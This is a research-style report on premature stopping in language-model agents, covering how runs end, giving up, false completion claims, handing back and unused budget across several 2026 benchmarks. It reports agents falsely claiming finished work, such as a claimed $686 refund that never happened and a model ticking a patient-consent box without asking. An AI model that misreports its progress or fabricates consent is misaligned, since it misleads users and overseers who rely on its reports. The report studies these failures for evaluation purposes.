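# Premature stopping and low persistence in language-model agents

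## How an agent's run ends, and what counts as stopping too early

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that repeatedly calls tools such as a command line or a web browser and reads what they return until the run ends. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and process business records, and researchers evaluate them by setting tasks and scoring the results. Agents often stop before a task is done. Some give up, some report success when they have not succeeded, some hand the work back with a question, and some submit a thin answer with most of their budget unused. This is called premature stopping. Its opposite is persistence, an agent's tendency to continue useful work while budget remains and the task is unfinished. Premature stopping affects how evaluation results should be read, because a score only shows how far the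 agent had got when it stopped.

In this report, a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end. The harness, which some sources call a "scaffold", is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the tools, manages the text that goes into the model and sets what ends a run. The budget is the most an agent may use in a run, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), tool calls, time or paid feedback.

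### The agent loop and its endings

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user. If the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can repeat hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

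This loop does not check the work against the request. The harness ends the turn when a message contains no tool call, so a mid-task progress note would end it just as a message announcing that the new file is in place does. The prompt also grows with every round, and each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter substitute, a process called compaction, so that the same agent can continue.

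Other harnesses require the agent to end the run explicitly. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 simulated business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and document management. To end a run, an agent submits a reply of type "final", which the instructions permit "whether complete or incomplete". The harness then asks the agent whether it is sure, and the run ends only after a second "final".

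Asking the user a question also ends a turn. In a chat, the user answers and the next turn begins, but in an unattended evaluation there is usually nobody to answer.

Some runs end without the agent choosing to stop. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents ten hours and five million tokens to process workloads of several million records. When either limit was reached, the harness killed the run, scored the answers in the output file and substituted uninformative answers for any that were missing. Runs also crash because a model provider's service fails or a machine goes down. From scores alone, a crash and an abandoned task can look identical. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had coding agents write programs that play games, and they count a session as "self-terminated" only if the agent ended it. They exclude sessions ended by a time cap,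 a usage quota or an operator from their estimates of when agents naturally quit, which is sensible for any study of early stopping.

An early stop is a run that the agent itself ends while the task is unfinished, achievable and within budget.

### Giving up, false completion, handing back and underspending

The clearest case of giving up comes from a long document task in SkillHorizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages. It completed 11, used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts, and submitted a final answer. When the harness prompted it to confirm, it submitted again without using another tool. Its context had not been compacted, so it could still see all its earlier work. The task was achievable within the allowance. Liu and colleagues had a rule-based program complete every task through the same public tools, and they set each allowance at the number of calls the program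 needed plus a margin. At the agent's own pace of about 16 attempts per page, all 81 pages would have taken some 1,270 attempts. Later pages build on earlier ones and may take more attempts, but the allowance had room for that.

In a false completion, the agent reports that the task is done when it isn't. *WorldLeague* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on physical tasks. An episode ends when the model declares completion or when its interaction budget runs out. Of 279 final declarations, 41 matched a physical success and 196 earned no credit. Some of those 196 may be honest misreadings of the scene, but they still count as false completions. A more serious caveat is that none of the 201 episodes that ran out of budget succeeded. Many of the tasks may have been beyond the models however long they continued, and a false report on a task the model could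 not have completed is not an early stop.

Handing back means ending a turn to ask for confirmation, clarification or permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix ten failing software tests and goes home for the night. The agent fixes three, explains that the other seven have the same cause, and asks whether it should apply the same fix to them. The user would have said yes right away but isn't there to answer, so the seven tests are still failing in the morning.

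An agent underspends when it leaves most of its budget unused although more work would have helped. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard web-search questions in Chinese, using ReAct, a standard agent design that alternates reasoning and tool calls. The agent used its tool for opening web pages fewer than 0.1 times on average, and its accuracy stayed at 30.7% for every budget of 30 or more tool calls. A design that tracked the budget improved from 29.8% with a budget of 3 calls to 37.4% with 200. That design also added a step for verifying answers, so the gain didn't come only from using more of the budget, but a larger budget clearly could help.

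These forms overlap, so an evaluator who gives each run a single label loses information. Three of them describe the agent's closing message, while underspending describes how much of the budget was left. A run that stops after 11 of 81 pages is a false completion if the last message claims all 81, giving up if it admits to 11, and handing back if it asks whether to do the rest. In all three cases it is also underspending. In *WorldLeague*, Gemini and Jev had used a median of only 19% and 15% of their budgets when they made an incorrect declaration, which is a false completion that also leaves a large unused allowance (the share of the budget left when the run ends).

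### When a stop is legitimate

An agent is often right to stop, most obviously when it has finished the task. Successful runs in SkillHorizon typically needed about 10% more tool calls than the reference program and left the rest of their allowed calls unused. Unused calls therefore don't show that an agent stopped too early unless someone has also checked the result.

A task may also be impossible, or out of reach for this agent, and then further work wastes money. *BAGEN* (2026) examines a rule that ends a run as soon as the model predicts that the task is infeasible. The paper calls it a "false abort" when the rule ends a run that would have succeeded, and a "false continue" when it lets a run go on that ends in failure. An agent that decides for itself when to stop can make the same two errors, but only the false abort counts as stopping too early. The agent's own statement that a task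 can't be done doesn't show whether stopping was right, so identifying a false abort takes evidence from outside the run, such as a reference solution or another attempt that succeeded.

An agent may also stop because it needs permission. The prompt that Codex sends to the model lists the folders the agent may write to and the rules for when it must ask the user before running a command. An agent that stops because of these limits is following its instructions, so the stop should not be counted as a lack of persistence.

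A boundary may apply to only part of a task. Sonthalia and colleagues routed web access through a filter that blocked sites hosting the answers and displayed the notice "This resource is prohibited. Do not attempt to circumvent." An agent that sees this notice should give up on downloading from the blocked site but continue the task, because it can still write a program or train a small model of its own.

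### The effort norm

All of this depends on what "unfinished" means, and most instructions don't specify when a task is finished. For example, an agent asked to "improve this program's speed" might spend twenty minutes cutting the running time from 900 milliseconds to 600, then stop. Whether that is too early depends on how fast is fast enough and how much time and money the improvement is worth. The instruction specifies neither, so the agent has to guess both. The result of the guess is an effort norm, a stated or assumed expectation of how much work a task deserves.

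By contrast, the instruction "reach 200 ms, using up to four hours" sets both a target and a limit. An agent that stops at 600 ms after twenty minutes has stopped early, provided that 200 ms is achievable. If it reaches 195 ms in twenty minutes, it has finished the task and doesn't need the remaining time. If it is at 250 ms after four hours, it has run out of time and is right to stop. The agent may behave identically under both instructions, but only this one gives grounds for calling a stop early.

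The game experiments come close to directly testing what agents do when nobody states a norm. Huang and Xiao gave each agent a description of a game, an interface, an empty file for its program and general-purpose tools, but no budget or clock. When an agent saw evidence that it had solved the game, it polished its program for a while and quit. Most sessions ended without such evidence, after an amount of text that was characteristic of the model. The fitted figure was 102,000 fresh input tokens (a count that leaves out text re-read from a cache) for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the choice of game made little difference, and each model's median stopping points agreed across games to within a factor of 1.15.

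Huang and Xiao call this an "effective transcript budget" and say that the term describes behaviour without identifying a mechanism. Individual sessions varied two- to threefold within the same model and game, so the budget predicts little about any single run. Still, each model seems to have its own default on open-ended tasks, so comparing two models on such a task partly compares their defaults.

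### Elicitation

The agent that published 11 of 81 pages scored zero for task success, the same as an agent that can't publish any. Stopping early can therefore make an agent's score understate its ability. Elicitation means trying to close the gap between score and ability by changing the prompts, tools or harness to get the best performance a model can already give, without retraining it.

The effect can be large. On the same 50 finance tasks, with the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 18% in the main SkillHorizon harness and on 84% when Liu and colleagues ran it in Codex. Failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. But the switch to Codex also changed the tool interface, the route to the model provider and the handling of context, so it is unclear how much of the 66-point gain came from the agent's persistence and how much from easier tools. Further tests are needed to tell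 whether a given shortfall reflects a limit of ability or a default behaviour.

### Why long tasks suffer more

A long task gives a model hundreds or thousands of chances to stop at the wrong moment, compared with one for a single question. Suppose that at each step an agent has the same small probability *p* of wrongly ending the run, independent of the other steps. The probability that the run is still going after *n* steps is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, about 90% of runs are still going after 100 steps, and about 18% after 1,715 steps, the allowance in the 81-page task. Half of all runs have ended by step 693.

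| Steps | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,715 | 84% | 18% | under 0.001% |

These rates are invented, and the calculation covers only stopping. An agent that reaches the last step may still have done the work wrong. The result also depends on what counts as a step. The SkillHorizon harness lets an agent send up to 32 tool calls in one reply, and the agent can end the run only between replies. With full batches, 1,715 calls take 54 replies, and if the chance of stopping were 0.1% per reply, about 95% of runs would reach the end.

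*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to failure of any kind and measures task length by the time a human would need. If the rate of failure is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that this fitted data on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reasonably well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's revised view, from 2026, that the rate of failure probably declines as a task goes on. It argues that the success curves can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate, produces the same shape of curve as a rate that falls within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one release of METR's data, they suggest that the rate does not simply fall for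 five leading models, under assumptions that Zhao lists but can't verify. In a later release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

The game experiments give a reason to doubt that an agent's chance of stopping is constant and independent from step to step. If agents tend to quit after roughly the same amount of text, the chance of stopping is low at first and rises as the transcript approaches that length. Stopping would then rarely affect short tasks, and it would affect long tasks more than a constant rate fitted to the short ones predicts. The steps aren't independent either, since Huang and Xiao's agents almost never quit right after a failing result.

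The 0.1% rate is not universal. Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, completed a SkillHorizon logistics task with 256 bookings after 3,571 tool attempts, 170 of which returned errors. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of ending the run early, a run would last that long only about 3% of the time. Grok succeeded on 25 of the 30 logistics tasks in the longest group.

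## Finding early stops in run records and measuring how common they are

Pass rates alone can't reveal early stops, because an agent that quits after ten minutes and an agent that works until the limit both score zero if the task is unfinished. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record what ended each run, how much of the task the agent had completed, and how much of the budget remained. An early stop is a run that the agent ended itself with little of the task done and much of the budget left. Counting these runs doesn't explain why the agents stopped, so someone also has to read a sample of the transcripts. The cut-offs for "little" and "much" are arbitrary, so the evaluator should repeat the count with different ones.

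### Why each run ended

The reason a run ended is easiest to record when it ends. The record should distinguish a deliberate final answer from a message that merely contained no tool call. It should also name any limit that ended the run and mark crashes and operator interventions. When someone resumes an interrupted run, the parts should count as one run.

Three benchmarks from 2026 allow a comparison. Liu and colleagues ran five models on their 1,050 SkillHorizon business tasks, for a total of 5,250 runs. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had 14 models act as patient advocates in 47 simulated cases, such as getting a new walker for a patient with two public insurance plans, with a limit of 150 actions per case. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks with a limit of 90 minutes each.

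| Source | Failed runs | Agent ended the run | A limit ended the run | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,826 | 2,558 (91%) | 169 (6%) | 99 (4%) |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 1,053 | 744 (71%) | 219 (21%) | 90 (9%) |
| Li and colleagues | 660 | 124 (19%) | 518 (78%) | 18 (3%) |

The share of runs that agents end themselves depends heavily on how tight the limit is, so the last row doesn't show that its models are the most persistent. SkillHorizon agents always had more tool calls than a working solution needs. Li and colleagues adjusted their tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong model, to finish in an hour and a half. A time limit that cuts off most runs also hides some early stops, because an agent that would have quit at minute 100 is cut off at minute 90.

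The counts for each reason a run ended should also add up to the total number of runs. Seventeen models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, and Li and colleagues count 50 passes, which leaves 732 failures. Their breakdown covers only 660 of these. Depending on how the other 72 ended, the agents themselves ended between 17% and 27% of the failed runs.

An agent can end a run voluntarily without stopping early. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia and colleagues gave each agent a file of 2.6 to 5.6 million items and one question to answer about every item. The three tasks were to extract an attribute from a product listing, judge how well a product matched a search query, and estimate whether a language model had written a document. Asking a large model about every item would have been too expensive (about $17,000 for Anthropic's Opus 5 on the search task), so the agent had to write a program or train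 a small model to do the work cheaply. Ten models attempted each task twice.

Agents ended 39 of those 60 runs (65%) by calling a tool that marks the task complete. The harness stopped the other 21 when they reached the limit of five million tokens. Sonthalia and colleagues don't count how many of the 39 were premature, so the rate of early stops could be much lower than 65%.

### Completion and unused allowance

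A pass-or-fail grader can't measure how much of a task an agent completed. SkillHorizon tasks consist of smaller goals, such as a published page, a repaired device or an accepted booking, and the grader counts how many are met when the run ends. The score is out of all the goals, including those in stages the agent never reached. Otherwise, an agent that attempted one page in ten and got it right would score 100%.

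Unused allowance is a share of the budget, so the evaluator must count usage by the same rules that the limit uses. In SkillHorizon, for example, a rejected tool call counts toward the limit but a retry after a network fault doesn't. If a run has several limits, each needs its own figure, because an agent with most of its tool calls left may be almost out of time.

This fraction only means something if the allowance bears some relation to the work. Liu and colleagues set both from the successful run of their rule-based reference program on each task. The workload of a task is the total number of tokens in the program's tool calls and the results they returned. They sorted tasks by workload into five bands of 210 tasks, with 30 from each of seven business environments, and named each band after its upper limit. The smallest is 64K, up to about 65,000 tokens, and the largest is 1M, from about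 524,000 to 1,049,000. The allowance of tool calls is

B = R + ⌈A/2⌉,

where *R* is the number of calls the reference program made and *A* is the number of those that carried out business operations rather than, say, looking something up. If the program made 1,000 calls, 800 of them business operations, the agent may make 1,400.

Because *A* can't exceed *R*, the allowance is at most about one and a half times the number of calls the program made. An agent with more than half its allowance left has made fewer than three-quarters as many calls as the program. It could have found a shorter way, but if it also failed the task, an early stop is the likelier explanation. The flat limit of 150 actions in BABA-Bench doesn't support this inference, because an agent could finish an easy case properly with most of its actions left.

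### Cross-tabulating the results

Liu and colleagues looked at failed final answers, which the agent submitted and the grader rejected. The harness had prompted the agent to confirm each submission, so these runs didn't end by accident. The researchers counted the answers submitted with under 25% of the goals complete and over 50% of the allowance unused. The last two columns of the table below give the share of each model's measured failed final answers that met both conditions.

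| Workload | Measured failed final answers | Met both conditions | Share of measured answers | Share of all 1,050 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 3.0% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% | 67.3% | 16.0% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% | 83.0% | 48.1% |

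The number 1,050 is easy to confuse because it is the number of tasks in the benchmark, the number of runs per model (each model attempted every task once), and the number of runs per band (five models on 210 tasks).

At 1M, agents succeeded in 234 of the 1,050 runs, submitted failed final answers in 742, and failed in other ways, including by reaching the limit, in the remaining 74. Completion and unused allowance are both available for 706 of the 742 failed final answers. The same 381 early stops are thus 54.0% of the measured failed final answers, 51.3% of all failed final answers, 46.7% of all failures and 36.3% of all runs. The first percentage is the one to use for describing what a failed answer usually looks like, and the last is the one to use for estimating how often an agent will quit on a long task.

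The missing measurements don't change the result much. The share of failed final answers that met the conditions would be 51.3% if none of the 36 unmeasured answers met them, and 56.2% if all of them did. The 2.4% figure is based on only five runs, and its 95% interval is about 1% to 6% if runs are treated as independent, which they aren't quite. The rise from 2.4% to 54.0% is still far too large for chance to explain.

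Early stops account for a much larger share of the worst results at 1M, the longest task length, than at 64K. At 64K, agents completed under a quarter of the goals in about 24 runs, and they quit with over half their calls left in only 5 of those. At 1M, agents completed under a quarter of the goals in about 495 runs, and they quit with over half their calls left in 381 of those (77%).

### Testing the cut-offs

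Liu and colleagues repeated the count with other thresholds for unused allowance. With 40% instead of 50%, the share at 1M rises to 58.9%, and with 60% it falls to 47.5%. At 64K it is 2.4% with either threshold, so the trend doesn't depend on this choice. The completion threshold should be varied too, because some tasks have few goals. A research task at 64K has three review rounds, so an agent must complete none to fall below 25%. At 1M it has five or six, so an agent can complete one and still be below 25%. This makes the conditions somewhat easier to meet on the longer research tasks, but it can't account for much of the overall rise, since most environments have many more goals per task.

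The conditions are also narrow. The table excludes 656 runs, across all bands, in which agents completed at least three-quarters of the goals but not all of them. Some of those must be early stops too. A lower completion cutoff for "little done" makes the label more certain but misses more cases, so it helps to report both a strict count and a loose one.

### Which models stopped early

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small Google model, accounts for much of the rise. At 64K it succeeded on 78.6% of tasks, and when it gave a final answer that failed, it had completed a median of 66.7% of the goals and had a median of 18.1% of the allowance left. At 1M it succeeded on only 8.1% of tasks, and the medians for failed answers were 1.2% of the goals completed and 96.1% of the allowance left.

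GPT-5.6 Sol changed less abruptly. Its median completion at failed final answers fell from 66.7% to 17.1%, and median unused allowance rose from 8.7% to 53.9%. The run that stopped at 11 of 81 pages comes from this group and easily meets both conditions, with 13.6% of the pages complete and 90.0% of the allowance unused.

These two models produced about 244 of the 381 early stops at 1M. The other three, Grok 4.6, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed less often, but about 137 of their 335 measured failed final answers (41%) were also early stops.

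An agent that always quit after the same amount of work would leave more of its allowance unused as tasks grew, so a rising unused share doesn't prove that agents do less work on longer tasks. Huang and Xiao's game experiments suggest that some agents do quit after a roughly fixed amount of work when they see no sign of success, and Gemini's figures fit this pattern. Between 64K and 1M, the reference program's business calls grew by a factor of roughly 10 to 20, depending on the environment, while the share of its allowance that Gemini had used at its median failed answer fell by a factor of 20, from about 82% to about 4%. Gemini therefore probably made about the same number of calls or fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from about 91% to 46%, so it made several times as many calls on the longest tasks but still stopped well short of its allowance. These estimates are rough because the medians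 mix seven environments, but they suggest that only GPT-5.6 Sol did more work as the tasks grew.

### Reading the transcripts

A run from *Agent in a Bottle* is the clearest argument for reading transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, working on the search task, opened the input file with a tool that displays at most 50 KB at a time. The tool showed the first 49 lines and a notice that there were more. The agent concluded that the file held 49 items, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete. The file held about 2.6 million items, and the agent had almost 4.95 million of its five million tokens left.

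A misread file caused what looks in the run record like an extreme early stop. An instruction to work harder might only have made the 49 answers more careful. A tool that reported the file's total number of lines might have prevented the error. Sonthalia and colleagues note that this model frequently marked tasks complete early, so the misreading may not explain its other runs.

Their two runs of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on product listings show another limit of these numbers. Both times the agent gave the whole file to a small ready-made model without training it. The small model scored 0.194 and 0.113 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.444 when Sonnet 5 answered sampled items directly. One run had used 4.68 million tokens and the other 1.00 million. Both runs were complete when measured by the number of answers. The run that used 1.00 million tokens had 80% of its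 tokens left and could have tried a better method, while the other had few left. The measure of completion therefore has to reflect the quality of the answers when the task is mainly about quality.

A useful sample includes runs from every model and several tasks, with more drawn from the part of the table where early stops are expected. For each run, the reviewer should check what the agent wrote last, whether it knew that work remained, what reason it gave for stopping, and what happened just before. The SkillHorizon instructions help because they require an agent that ends an incomplete task to say what is unfinished and why it is stopping. The agent's explanation may help show why it stopped, but it doesn't prove the cause.

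Sorting runs by task as well as by model can expose problems with the grader. Li and colleagues found seven different models that stopped on the same task after earning between 80% and 87% of the available credit, each with about 20 minutes left. A cluster like this is a reason to check whether the instructions make the remaining requirements clear, since that benchmark hides its final checks from the agent.

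An agent may also stop because it doesn't know how to continue. In BABA-Bench, only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed all checks rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. An agent that can follow a route but can't find one may finish early because it sees nothing left to try, and in a table of how runs ended, this looks the same as carelessness.

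SkillHorizon measures the same thing for individual goals. After failing a check on a goal, agents never submitted that goal for another check in 5.4% of cases at 64K and 10.1% at 1M. The share of cases where they tried again but never passed rose faster, from 5.8% to 15.8%. So agents usually retried the goals they had failed, even on the longest tasks. These figures exclude goals the agents never attempted.

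This work needs more than one reader. Vasudevan and colleagues had two reviewers label agents' closing summaries without seeing the model or the grade. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Other reviewers had to settle the disagreements.

### Unspent budget in finished tasks

Evaluators shouldn't rank models by average budget use, because a model that finishes a task with budget left over has been efficient. Average use also doesn't reveal early stops. Across all workloads, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest median budget use of the five SkillHorizon models (82.3%) and the lowest success rate (18.6%), while Grok 4.6 used 76.7% and succeeded on 71.8%. Gemini's median was only a little lower, at 70.7%, even though its failed answers at 1M left 96% of the budget unused. The median hid this because it pooled short tasks with long ones. Evaluators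 should therefore compare unused budget only among failed runs on tasks of similar size.

### Why runs with compaction look better

The SkillHorizon harness compacts the conversation when the input reaches an estimated 200,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues compared runs with and without compaction, giving equal weight to each of the 95 combinations of environment, workload and model that had both kinds of run. Agents completed 71.3% of goals and 41.1% of tasks in runs with compaction, compared with 37.0% and 23.4% in runs without it.

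Liu and colleagues say plainly that this apparently strong result doesn't show that compaction helps. The runs with compaction averaged 1,159 tool calls, and the runs without it averaged 303. An agent that quits after 50 calls never accumulates enough text to trigger compaction, so its failure is counted in the group without it, while persistent agents reach the threshold and are counted in the other group. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias. A treatment can seem to help patients live longer because those who die early never receive it.

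A comparison within the runs that used compaction points the other way. The agent passed its first check 84.5% of the time when a step depended on earlier results that were still in the context in full, and 77.2% of the time when compaction had removed those results. After retries, the rates were 91.8% and 89.8%, but the steps with removed results needed about twice as many additional checks. The steps may have differed in difficulty, so this isn't conclusive either. To measure the effect properly, an evaluator would have to assign compaction settings at random and compare all the runs under each setting, including the short ones.

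Anything that happens only late in a run can mislead in the same way. Agents that write progress notes or run a final round of tests will look better than those that don't, partly because agents that stopped early never got that far.

### What a larger budget can fix

Raising the limit on tool calls or actions will rarely help if agents rarely reach it. In SkillHorizon, the tool-call limit ended 169 of 2,826 failed runs, so a higher limit could have extended at most 6% of them, unless agents pace themselves by the limit they see. How often agents reach the limit differs by model. In BABA-Bench, all 87 incomplete runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit of 150 actions, whereas the model Inkling used all 150 in 54% of its runs.

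Liu and colleagues also scored recorded runs twice, once after as many calls as the reference program had made and again at the full allowance. They included only runs in which the agent had already failed at least one check by the earlier point. At 64K, the extra calls raised completion from 61.0% to 88.6% of goals, but at 1M only from 51.2% to 56.9%. Longer tasks may well be harder to rescue, but part of the difference arises because runs that had already ended by the earlier point have the same score at both.

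Even a run that hits the turn limit may not need more budget. In *SynthDCB* (2026), a benchmark of device control with a limit of 20 turns, the researchers replayed 83 runs that the limit had cut off and let them continue for up to 50. The extra turns made little difference for most models. The gain in goals achieved was 0.13 percentage points for each GPT model, 3.1 for DeepSeek and 14.7 for Gemini. Many agents had also carried on after they had done enough to succeed. When the researchers cut agents off at turn 10 and let the simulation play out, the success rate was 19 to 45 points higher than when they counted only the successful runs that agents had ended by then.

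Sonthalia and colleagues did a similar test. They repeated the 21 runs that had exhausted their tokens, with the same stated budget, but the harness no longer stopped the agent when it ran out. Opus 5's average score for detecting machine-written documents rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where guessing would score 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on product listings rose from 0.184 to 0.386. On the search task, its score rose by only 0.074, to about half of what the model scores when it answers items directly. Each run was repeated only once, so some of these changes may be luck.

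GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a model's stopping behavior on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its behavior on another. On the longest SkillHorizon tasks, it typically quit with half its allowance left. But in four of its six runs in *Agent in a Bottle*, it used all five million tokens without delivering the required output file. In one of those runs, it had noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another.

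## False claims that a task is complete, and checks that define "done"

An agent that openly gives up at least tells the user that work remains, but one that falsely claims completion gives no such warning. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, when the database showed neither. The customer has no reason to check until the money fails to arrive.

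### How false completions arise

Agents sometimes mistake partial progress for a finished project. Projects that outlast one context window are prone to this because a new agent takes over files it did not write. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) covers such projects, and a set of notes on it with the same title describes a later agent that sees how much already exists and declares the whole project finished.

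Too little testing has the same result. Li and colleagues designed Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench to expose this problem. The public tests cover only command-line behaviour, file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the credit comes from hidden tests, so an agent that stops when the public tests pass may not have checked its work on the renamed fields, missing values, rotated images and other awkward inputs they use.

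Agents also tend to overrate their own work. In a 2026 account of its work on harnesses, Anthropic reports that agents confidently praised their own output even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where there is no pass-or-fail test. Reasoning at length doesn't reliably prevent false claims. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which reasons before it answers, made them in 79% of its failures, the largest share among the eight model families in Advani's customer-service data. It tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking that it had.

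An agent may also report success after seeing that the task isn't done. This is the most serious possibility and the hardest to establish.

### Telling a mistake from a misreport

A reviewer can't tell from the closing message alone whether an agent falsely claimed to have finished the task. The reviewer has to compare the message with what the agent had done and seen before writing it.

Contrary evidence in the transcript is not enough to show a misreport. For example, the agent in *Agent in a Bottle* that wrote 49 answers for 2.6 million items had misread its input file, despite a notice that the file contained more.

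Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments. There, the best predictor of a false claim was that the agent had only read data before reporting success. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried the same change several times. A reviewer can therefore look for the tool call that would have made each change mentioned in the closing message. If there is no such call, the claim had no basis, though it may not have been a deliberate deception.

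BABA-Bench, the patient-advocacy benchmark, has a clearer case. Anthropic's Opus 5 was arranging a mobility scooter for a patient. A consent form required it to confirm that the patient had reviewed when the authority would end and how to revoke it. Opus 5 ticked the box without asking the patient. It later told a wheelchair clinic that the patient had consented to an evaluation there, but the consent covered only a primary care office. The form stated what to confirm and the transcript contains no such conversation, so the agent had enough information to see that the confirmation was unsupported. Vasudevan and colleagues found the same false tick in all 16 runs that reached every required outcome in this case. This looks more like a habit of filling in whatever gets a form accepted than a plan to deceive, but the transcript doesn't prove either.

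The best evidence that an agent knowingly misreported its progress is its own earlier work. For example, the agent might note in its reasoning that a feature doesn't work and then list it as working, or rewrite a test that has just failed so that it passes. In one application that Anthropic's agents built, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. If the agent that wrote this stub had reported that recording was finished, the code would show that the claim was false. The reviewer should still check whether compaction had removed the relevant part of the conversation before the agent wrote its report.

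Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, give a reason to suspect error before deceit when an agent falsely claims to have finished. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and told agents to end every message to the customer with a tag showing whether they were gathering information, were ready to act, had acted but not finished, or had completed the task. They then replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to find the correct tags.

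On the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose a correct status tag 91% to 99% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags at that point understated progress by naming a stage the task had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. Three newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, were correct 74% to 100% of the time mid-task but only 48% to 64% of the time after completion, when every wrong tag named an earlier stage. (The Astra figures ignore a formatting error that made its tags unreadable to the harness.) Understating progress does not make an agent look good, so a wrong status is weak evidence of dishonesty.

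However, the errors can shift towards false completion. In scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of reports that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was equally unfinished. Perhaps some agents took "completed" to mean their own part was over. A harness that ended the whole job on that tag would still stop too early.

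### How often it happens

In Vasudevan and colleagues' blind review of BABA-Bench closing summaries, 717 summaries clearly claimed completion, but 233 of these (32%) came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes. Another 34% of summaries mixed finished and open work, and the researchers excluded them. The 32% is approximate because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately. It is also lenient, because a claim counted as true even if the agent reached the outcomes by breaking a rule, such as the need for consent. Agents broke a rule in 28% of the runs that reached the outcomes.

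The agents had to link each claim in this summary to evidence, so asking for evidence did not by itself prevent false claims.

Opus 5's claims of completion were the most reliable (88% were true) and Haiku 4.5's the least (30%). But Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 115 of its 141 runs, and Haiku 4.5 in only 19, so Opus 5 had far fewer failures to misreport, and its higher percentage doesn't show that it is more candid when it fails. If each model had clearly claimed completion after half of its successes, the published percentages would imply false claims after about 30% of Opus 5's failures and 18% of Haiku 4.5's. The true shares depend on how often each model claimed completion after succeeding, so evaluators comparing candour should report false claims as a share of failed runs.

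Advani classified failed τ²-bench runs by the wording of the last message. A phrase such as "has been cancelled" counted as a claim of success, unless the message also contained an admission such as "I cannot". In 21% of failures, the message was ambiguous and counted as neither. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the label in 91.5% of cases.

| Source | Basis for calling a claim false | Share of failed runs | Share of all runs |
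|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Reviewers read the final summary | 22% | 12% |
| Advani, airline tasks | Wording of the last message | 45% | 10% |
| Advani, retail tasks | Wording of the last message | 47% | 10% |
| Advani, telecom tasks | Wording of the last message | 3% | 0.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Agent stopped after earning at least 75% of the credit | 2% | 2% |

Not all false claims of completion are early stops. A BABA-Bench agent that has used all 150 actions may still submit a summary, and Advani counts false claims whether or not the agent could have continued. Among failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls (51, compared with 34), so a lack of effort does not explain their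 claims. Of the AppWorld failures with an explicit verdict, 75.8% were false claims. That figure covers older models such as GPT-4o and excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent gave no verdict.

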